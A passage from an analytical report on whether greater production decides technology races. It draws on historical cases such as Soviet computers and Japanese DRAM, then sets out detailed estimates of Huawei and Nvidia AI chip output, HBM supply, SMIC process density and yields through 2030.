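New equipment alone did not solve the problem. In 1976 a Japanese company delivered a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory. The factory could make 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year it delivered the factory.

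Central planning may explain both the low output and the lag. Managers had to meet production quotas, so they had little reason to try new designs or reject bad parts. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had done, and research institutes designed machines that factories struggled to build. Western export controls also kept out equipment for mass-producing chips. It is therefore hard to say how much building more factories would have helped the Soviet Union catch up.

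Miller puts more weight on Soviet copying and the lack of customers. He told Big Think that a vast civilian market paid for research and large-scale production in the United States, while copying left Soviet engineers permanently behind. Copying alone cannot be the reason the Soviets lagged, because Japanese chipmakers also started with American technology and later overtook American companies. Unlike Soviet factories, the Japanese companies sold to customers who could buy elsewhere.

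The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few machines. It expected all other users to face shortages and delays, which would slow industrial modernisation and economic growth. This fits diffusion theory, which holds that using a technology widely matters more than having the best machines. But Miller argues that by the 1980s Soviet leaders thought they had already lost the arms race because they could not produce the computing power that precision weapons needed.

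### Japanese memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. HBM is stacked DRAM. Intel released the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970 and had 83% of the market in 1974. Ten years later it had about 1%, according to Robert Burgelman's *Fading Memories* (1994), a study of the company.

Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba had taken the memory chip market by manufacturing better. *Chip War* describes Hewlett-Packard's tests of memory chips from three Japanese and three American suppliers. Even the best American supplier's chips failed more than four times as often as the Japanese ones. Japanese companies could also borrow cheaply and kept building factories when demand was weak. By the mid-1980s they sold roughly three quarters of the world's DRAM, and by 1988 about half of all chips. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985,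 as did most of its American competitors.

Many people expected Japan to lead in computing and perhaps in military power. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reasoned that American forces depended on superior electronics, that electronics depended on chips, and that leadership in chips depended on high-volume production, which the United States was losing. Two years later the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested in *The Japan That Can Say No* that Japan could change the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. People now make much the same argument about AI chips.

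These expectations proved wrong. American companies dominated personal computers and then the internet. Intel, which by then focused on microprocessors, became the world's largest chipmaker in 1992, and the United States overtook Japan in total chip sales in 1993. The Japanese government's attempt to lead in AI, the Fifth Generation project, ran from 1982 to 1992 and produced no commercially successful computer.

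DRAM gave Japan little power over computing because one company's chips could easily replace another's. American computer makers bought whichever were cheapest, so Japanese factories lowered their costs. Intel's microprocessors were much harder to replace. IBM had chosen one for its personal computer in 1981, along with a Microsoft operating system, and other companies then wrote thousands of programs that ran only on this combination.

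DRAM prices rose after a 1986 trade agreement set minimum prices for Japanese chips, and by 1988 American computer makers could not get enough memory. Seven American companies, including IBM and Intel, announced plans for a joint DRAM factory in 1989. They abandoned the plan within months because memory was cheap again and few computer makers wanted to invest. South Korean companies were also entering the market. Samsung, which had licensed a design from the American company Micron in 1983, became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s.

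One can defend the claim that output decides who leads by arguing that microprocessors were the decisive chip and that the United States always made most of them, but this was much clearer afterwards than in the 1980s. The industry then saw DRAM as the product on which companies learned each new generation of manufacturing, and expected anyone who lost the DRAM market to fall behind in other chips too.

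Another defence is that Japan lost its lead before it could benefit. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, the trade agreement opened the Japanese market to foreign chips, and Japan's financial bubble burst in 1990. These events help explain why Japan's share of chip sales fell, but they explain less about why Japan did not lead in computing, because Intel and Microsoft had established their position before Japanese chip output peaked. Manufacturing still mattered somewhat. *Reversal of Fortune?* (1998), by Macher, Mowery and Hodges, attributes the American recovery partly to better factories and partly to a move into products where design mattered more.

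The United States and Taiwan are in a stronger position today than Japan was in the 1980s, because much AI software is written specifically for Nvidia's chips. China also cannot buy the best AI chips as freely as American companies could buy Japanese memory.

### What four cases can show

Historical cases can show how greater output helps, for example by letting one side replace its losses, try several methods at once or learn faster from its mistakes. One counterexample, Japanese DRAM, is enough to disprove the claim that the larger producer always wins. But four cases cannot show how often the larger producer wins, because people choose such cases knowing how they ended.

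Harrison acknowledges that smaller armies have often beaten much larger ones, though seldom in the two world wars. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents and found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of them. Someone who chose the Vietnam War as an example would conclude that output matters much less than the Second World War suggests.

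Hindsight also affects what people count and when they stop counting. In the First World War, the losing side made more field guns than the winners, 82,400 against 59,900, but fewer machine guns, aircraft and tanks. A historian who knows the result can easily decide that field guns mattered less. Someone who studied the chip industry only up to 1988 would have concluded that Japan had won. Harrison quotes the historian Richard Overy's remark that "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual outcome", although the Allies' GDP was already twice that of the Axis.

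The United States also came out ahead in all four cases, so its safe territory, large home market and ability to attract foreign scientists could explain the results just as well as its output does. A rival outproduced it only in memory chips, and the United States still led in computing.

The table compares each case with the five conditions under which greater output should decide a race. For the atomic bomb, it covers only the US-Soviet race.

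| Condition | War production | Atomic bomb | Soviet computers | Japanese DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product was scarce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only briefly |
| The rival could not buy or replace it | Mostly | No, it found its own uranium | Mostly | No |
| More of it kept paying off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, for leadership in computing |
| Results did not leak | Partly | No | Designs leaked, production skill mostly did not | No |
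| The race ended before the rival built its own supply | Yes | No | Yes | No, South Korea entered |
| **Did the larger producer lead?** | Yes, from 1942 | Yes, but alone for only four years | Yes | In memory chips, but not in computing |

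## Estimates of how much AI computing power each side produces

No official records show how many AI chips each side produces. Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, and Nvidia gives only occasional totals. Researchers estimate the rest from revenue, prices, memory supplies and press reports.

### How the estimates work

Analysts estimate computing power by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. They often express performance in H100-equivalents, counting Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, as one. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100.

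The length of the numbers matters because chips calculate faster with shorter ones, though less precisely. Huawei's older Ascend 910C does not directly support 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers and rates it at about 0.76 of an H100. On this measure the 910C beats its successor, the 950. However, the 950 can also use 4-bit numbers, at twice its 8-bit speed.

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's revenue from them by their average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. Nobody can check the Huawei figures this way, because Epoch AI takes them from other analysts.

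Forecasts need a different method, and Epoch AI bases its own on the supply of HBM. Most AI chips need a set amount of HBM, so its supply limits how many a company can finish. Epoch AI takes the number of wafers that memory makers devote to HBM, subtracts production losses, assigns each chip designer a share and divides that share by the memory in each chip. For 2026 it assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM, and that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller Chinese maker. If logic dies or packaging ran short before memory did, Huawei would make fewer chips than this method suggests.

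### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The chips fall into four groups, depending on where their memory comes from. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the performance figures above.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
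| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| **All** | | **1,500,000** | **0.58** | **870,000** |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s each. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with almost seven times the computing power. Its total computing power would be about 26 times Huawei's, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. The estimate most favourable to Huawei within Epoch AI's uncertainty range puts its output at 6% of Nvidia's, a gap of about 17 times.

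Half of the Huawei chips in this estimate are 950PRs, and that number comes from a press report about the company's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total matches the 1.5 million chips Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The match is only weak support for the estimate, because both reports may be based on the same plans, and companies do not always meet their plans.

The smuggling figures are even less reliable. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory, and calls the result highly speculative. But smuggled memory accounts for only about 230,000 of the chips. Without those chips, the gap would grow to about 32 times.

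H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications, so they probably overstate Huawei's computing power. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time waiting for data. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% its specifications imply. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, 384 in its current system against 72 in an Nvidia rack. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap, but Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show by how much.

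### With Chinese memory only

Most of the foreign memory that Huawei used in 2025 came from a stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Its second estimate therefore covers only what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. It also excludes the 950PR, because that chip uses slower memory.

In 2026 this leaves only the 240,000 chips in the third row of the table, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and to its chips having 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

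| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

By 2028 Chinese companies will make much more HBM, but Nvidia's chips will have improved much faster than Huawei's. So the gap in memory will shrink to less than a sixth of its earlier size, but the gap in computing power will only halve.

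The figure of 200 times for 2026 depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI bases it on a forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Both assumptions are reasonable, but without them Huawei's output for the year would be four times as high, and the gap would be about 50 times.

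Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Its 950DT is weak at arithmetic but has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, the newest Blackwell chip. Applying the same comparison to all 1.5 million Huawei chips, including those with foreign or slower memory, puts the gap in total bandwidth at about 18 times instead of 26. Bandwidth is a more useful measure for generating answers than for training, which needs more arithmetic.

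The 950DT also looks better when measured by bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that it costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, and at those prices the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar. This may no longer be true, because The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60% due to scarce components. The increase is direct evidence that Chinese buyers want more AI chips than they can get, which is the first condition for output to decide a race.

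### Scenarios to 2030

If Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI expects its output of AI computing power to rise about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia's would rise about fourfold, to nearly 100 million. If the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up in the early 2040s.

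Chinese memory production could grow faster than that. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China produces 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s a year. Nvidia would make about seven times as much even if its output had not grown since 2028. If Nvidia's output instead continued to double every year, it would make 22 to 33 times as much as Huawei.

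Large-scale smuggling would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI made these calculations before Huawei changed its plans. In September 2026, Huawei announced that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027. That is three quarters earlier than its original target, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026). A second version, the 960PR, will follow in the third quarter, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

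The new schedule narrows the expected gap between individual chips in 2027. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's that year, on 4-bit numbers. Huawei's 960DT will reach 4,000 trillion operations a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian trade report. Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows Blackwell, reaches 35,000 trillion. That is about nine times as much, compared with a current gap of about seven times.

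An earlier launch would help total output much less, because the 960DT needs so much memory. It has three times the memory (288 gigabytes) but only twice the computing power of the 950DT version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. With a fixed supply of memory, switching to the new chip would reduce the total computing power Huawei produces by a third. Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 also already assumes that Huawei will be making the 960.

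The 960PR may matter more. It has a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth and the same bandwidth per gigabyte as the 950PR, so Huawei probably intends to use slower memory again. Epoch AI had seen no sign of this in the earlier roadmap. If Huawei made 750,000 of these chips in 2028, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents, nearly doubling the estimate based on Chinese HBM. The total would still be below 2% of Nvidia's output.

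For its 2030 scenario, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would make only the Ascend 980, and guessed that the chip would perform 16,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. In its new roadmap, Huawei promises 28,000 trillion. It also promises 7,200 trillion on 8-bit numbers, slightly less than the 8,000 trillion that Epoch AI's guess would normally imply. The roadmap therefore raises the scenario's estimate of computing power by 75% if AI developers use 4-bit numbers in 2030, but lowers it by 10% if they use 8-bit numbers.

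These are plans for chips that Huawei has yet to deliver in volume. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up with demand.

### Why other estimates differ

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result without modelling memory. It uses two cases for Huawei's production. The middle case follows the highest public estimates for 2025 and assumes growth after that, while the high case doubles every figure.

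In the high case, Huawei produces about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the middle case it produces less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. These percentages fall even though Huawei's production doubles every year in McGuire's estimates, because he assumes that Nvidia makes 50% more chips each year and moves to much faster ones.

McGuire's high case and Epoch AI's estimate both come to about 4% for 2026, partly because two differences between them happen to roughly cancel out. McGuire assumes 2 million Huawei chips instead of 1.5 million, but he also credits Nvidia with more chips and more computing power, around 30 million H100-equivalents by the same conversion.

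McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s in 2027, but Huawei's new schedule has made that assumption out of date. If all of those chips were 960s, Huawei's share would double, to 4% in the high case. But 4 million 960DTs would need about 50 times as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Chinese makers to supply to Huawei in 2026. McGuire's method can produce such a high number because it doesn't account for limits on memory supply.

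The widest range comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it could get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all the logic dies China could make. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected Huawei to produce only 250,000 to 300,000. An estimate based on logic wafers can therefore be about 17 times as high as one based on memory.

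Patel and colleagues' lower figure is close to the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM, but the two estimates are not independent. Epoch AI takes its forecast of CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so an error in that forecast would affect both.

Market share in China is a separate measure from total computing power produced. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, from about 90% before export controls. Huawei's Eric Xu now claims that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Both statements can be true while Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China and cannot sell its best ones there.

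### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. A month later, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000. Later estimates were two to four times as high.

| Source | Date | Huawei chips in 2025 | In 2026 | In 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
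| US Department of Commerce (all of China) | June 2025 | 200,000 | | |
| Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | 400,000 (target) | | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (Chinese HBM only) | |
| McGuire, middle case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

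Part of the difference for 2025 comes from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC despite export controls, along with millions of HBM stacks from Samsung. Counting only what Chinese factories produced would have left out most of these chips.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it found more foreign memory, but Epoch AI now expects it to make almost twice as many. Foreign memory lasted longer than expected, but the main reason for the increase is the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed chips with slower memory as unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, to read the user's prompt, a task that needs less bandwidth than the rest of the model's work. The HBM shortage therefore limited Huawei's existing chips more than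 its new designs.

Forecasts of performance have erred in the other direction, by overestimating Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that memory bandwidth was growing faster in Chinese chips than in Western ones. They thought Chinese chips could catch up within a generation if this continued, but warned that controls on HBM might prevent it. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's Rubin has 22.

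Huawei's announcements allow a rough check on estimates of how many chips it has made. The company says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs, according to TechNode. At 384 chips each, those systems contain at least 384,000 chips. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had made roughly 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, but it is also consistent with a lower number, because the systems may include chips Huawei has made in 2026.

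DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Either deliveries will run well into 2027 or Huawei is making more of these chips than Epoch AI estimates.

The Department of Commerce's forecast for 2025 was probably too low by a factor of four. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 were wrong by the same factor, Nvidia would still produce six or seven times as much computing power as Huawei.

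### Other ways of counting

China made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). The count includes the cheap chips that run washing machines and chargers. Even if all 800,000 of Huawei's AI chips had been made entirely in China, they would have been only about one in 600,000 of the chips counted.

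Export values are also misleading. Ma reports that China exported integrated circuits worth $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier. The figure covers every kind of chip at its selling price, so it increases when memory prices rise, even if factories ship no more memory.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out companies on both sides. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. Adding Cambricon and the others therefore raises China's total for 2026 to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

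The companies missing from the US and Taiwanese total are much larger. Google, Amazon and AMD design their own AI chips, and about 48% of the world's HBM goes to companies other than Nvidia. If these companies get as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM as Nvidia does, the US and Taiwanese total is about 44 million H100-equivalents, or 40 times the Chinese total. This estimate is rough, and it is too high if their chips use memory less efficiently.

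| What is counted for 2026 | China | Nvidia or all non-Chinese makers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, Huawei and Nvidia | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 times |
| Memory bandwidth in H100s, Huawei and Nvidia | 1.2 million | 21 million | 18 times |
| H100-equivalents, all Chinese makers and Nvidia | 1.1 million | 23 million | 21 times |
| H100-equivalents, Huawei and Nvidia | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |
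| H100-equivalents, all makers | 1.1 million | 44 million | 40 times |
| H100-equivalents, Huawei with Chinese HBM only, and Nvidia | 0.12 million | 23 million | about 200 times |

The comparison of all makers is the most relevant to a race between the two sides, but also the least exact. The 200-fold gap shows how much China depended on foreign and slower memory in 2026, but it is not an estimate of China's production that year.

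The choice between these figures still affects each side's chance of winning less than the value of m in the contest function does. An 18 to 1 advantage gives the larger side an 81% chance of winning if m is 0.5, but even a 200 to 1 advantage gives it only a 63% chance if m is 0.1.

### Chips made and chips owned

All of these figures measure annual output, but a country's current AI capabilities depend on the chips it already has, including imported ones. Imports make China's stock larger than its production alone would indicate. In 2024, according to Blablová and Rahman, Chinese buyers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips.

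Estimates conflict on which side has more installed AI computing power. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has published figures that put China ahead of the United States. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States controlled more than 70% of the world's deployed computing power. Such totals depend on which processors count as AI hardware, the numerical precision at which analysts measure their speed, and whether a data centre counts for the country where it stands or for the country of the company that owns it.

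The difference between stock and output shrinks quickly when production grows fast. AI chips probably last between three and six years, according to Epoch AI. If output doubles every year, the latest year's chips make up more than half of all the computing power still in use, so older imports soon count for little. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, in 2024. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and, according to McGuire, more than six times that of the H20. The H20s shipped in 2024 therefore have less processing power in total than 170,000 H100s, an amount Nvidia produces in under three days at its estimated 2026 rate.

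## Teardowns and process data: why China makes fewer and weaker chips

Engineers can usually find out who made the parts inside a Huawei AI chip by taking it apart, which provides information that sales figures don't. In a teardown, they open the package and identify each die from its markings and layout. They also cut thin slices from the die and measure its transistors and wires under an electron microscope. These dimensions differ between foundries and processes, so they help show where a die came from and how advanced the process was.

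### Foreign parts in Huawei's chips

TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, examined several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. It found logic dies from TSMC and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A year earlier it had found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Notebookcheck quoted TSMC's reply that the 910C contained the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production had since stopped.

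Sales of the 910C therefore overstated what Chinese factories could make. The teardowns can't show by how much, because TechInsights opened only a few samples and SMIC may have made the dies in other 910Cs.

### SMIC's newest process

Teardowns of Huawei's phones show that SMIC has improved. The Kirin 9030, the processor in the Mate 80 Pro Max, is made with N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7 nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as denser than SMIC's previous process but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

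Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. They calculated densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC and 107.7 million for TSMC from the sizes of two standard building blocks, a simple logic gate and a circuit that stores one bit. These figures measure how tightly each process can pack transistors, and real chips are less dense. Without EUV, SMIC has roughly matched a process that TSMC introduced about five years earlier.

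Intel's process can pack about 60% more transistors into the same area than SMIC's, although SMIC is ahead on the spacing of the closest wires. Those wires, which only connect transistors within a small block, are 32.5 nm apart in the Kirin 9030 and 36 nm apart in Intel's newest laptop processors.

The Kirin 9030 also uses a lot of energy. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and does 20% more work on whole-number calculations. Apple's core therefore does more than five times as much of this work per unit of energy. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference partly to Apple's better core designs and partly to the denser TSMC processes Apple uses.

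Teardowns reveal little about cost or yield, because the chips sold in shops are the ones that worked, and engineers cannot tell from them how many others the factory threw away.

### Printing without EUV

In a single exposure, SMIC's immersion machines can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre. N+3 needs some lines only 32 nm apart, so SMIC has to build up the pattern in several steps, a method called multiple patterning.

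The simplest way to print lines closer together is to expose the same layer more than once, shifting the pattern so that new lines fall between the old ones. Another way starts with widely spaced ridges. The fab coats the sides of each ridge with a thin film and then removes the ridge, leaving two thin walls in its place. Doing this twice turns each ridge into four lines. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes the fins of its transistors this way, starting with ridges 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart. Extra exposures then cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

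Multiple patterning slows production. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a lithography machine can process only a third as many wafers for that layer, and the additional coating and etching occupy other machines. It also lowers the yield, because each pattern must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres and each step can introduce a defect.

SMIC still has room to improve, but the next steps are harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would probably have to quadruple the lines in at least one more layer of wiring, where doubling them is enough today. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 in the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Huawei was selling phones with 5 nm chips from TSMC in 2020, so SMIC would be about eight years behind TSMC,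 compared with five years for N+3.

TSMC will also keep improving its processes. Its N3P process is already twice as dense as SMIC's N+3, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a density lead of about two to one through 2030.

Density explains only part of the weakness of Huawei's chips. Nvidia's Rubin, which uses N3P, is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. Twice the density and logic dies twice as large would account for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of four or so must have other causes, such as the design of the arithmetic units, higher clock speeds and a larger power supply.

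### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

The yield formula, e^(−D × A), shows how much Huawei gains from smaller dies. Epoch AI applies it to the Kirin 9020, an earlier 137-square-millimetre SMIC phone chip, and assumes that 70% of these dies work. This gives a defect rate D of −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, the yield for an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the largest a lithography machine can print, is e^(−0.26 × 8), or about 12%.

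The table uses the same defect rate for Huawei's AI chips. The last column is the area of a 12-inch wafer divided by the die area and multiplied by the yield, ignoring the incomplete dies at the edge.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 18% | 19 |
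| Nearly the largest possible | 800 | 12% | 11 |

The Ascend 910C and Ascend 950 each need two logic dies, so one wafer would yield about nine 910Cs or 31 950s. The 950's dies are 40% smaller, which gives Huawei more than three times as many chips per wafer and about twice the total area of working silicon. Huawei had less reason to use smaller dies in the 910C because many of that chip's dies came from TSMC, whose process was more mature.

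These yields assume that 70% of the phone dies work. If 85% worked, the yield of the Ascend 950's dies would be 62%, and if half worked, it would be 13%. Designers can include spare circuits that take over from faulty ones, so more dies may be usable than the formula implies.

TechInsights was more pessimistic in March 2026, when it argued in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because their dies are much larger than those of phone chips and yields would be too low. Epoch AI, however, believes that Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950. The two views are easier to reconcile if TechInsights was considering dies of 800 square millimetres. Two months later, in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), TechInsights suggested that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

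### Memory

Huawei's output also depends on how quickly CXMT can make more HBM. The forecast behind Epoch AI's estimates has HBM production rising from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. By 2030 it could reach ten times the 2026 level, but CXMT would have to triple its total memory capacity and devote more than 30% of it to HBM, up from 9% now.

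More wafers don't translate directly into more HBM, because CXMT has to thin the memory dies, run vertical connections through them and stack them, and one bad die or connection can ruin a stack. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best, but CXMT seems closer in ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found its memory alongside Samsung's in the most expensive version of Huawei's phone, and X-ray scans suggested that CXMT's process was roughly one generation behind.

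CXMT has plenty of money to expand. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times as much as a year earlier. But much of the increase came from high prices for ordinary memory, which may give the company a reason to keep making ordinary memory instead of HBM.

### Competition for SMIC's factories

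*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that about fifteen Chinese companies are trying to get AI chips made on SMIC's 7 nm production lines, and describes access to those lines as a more immediate constraint than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. But the 93.7% figure includes the older kinds of chip that make up most of SMIC's business.

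TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts TSMC's capacity at 3 nm alone at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter. Patel and colleagues estimated 60,000 for all of SMIC's advanced lines. Each TSMC wafer also holds about twice as many transistors, so TSMC's 3 nm lines could produce five to six times as many transistors as all of SMIC's advanced lines, even before counting SMIC's lower yields.

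Yet Huawei's AI chips should need only a small part of SMIC's capacity. At the yields in the table, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 35,000 wafers, less than three weeks of production. This supports Epoch AI's view that memory is the main limit. But the memory limit doesn't explain why Huawei plans only 750,000 of the 950PR, the version that needs no HBM. Phone chips and orders from other customers may take up much of the capacity, SMIC may be able to run N+3 on only some of its lines, or yields may be far below 35%.

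SMIC is no longer the only company with the technology. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has told SMIC to license N+3 and the previous process to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. But Hua Hong will also need immersion lithography machines. Chinese chipmakers buy most of these from ASML, and Dutch export rules already restrict the more advanced models.

Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun making immersion machines in China, Potkin reported in July 2026 in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Potkin's source said the Chinese machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts also said that a fab needs machines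 that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which a handful of early units cannot prove.

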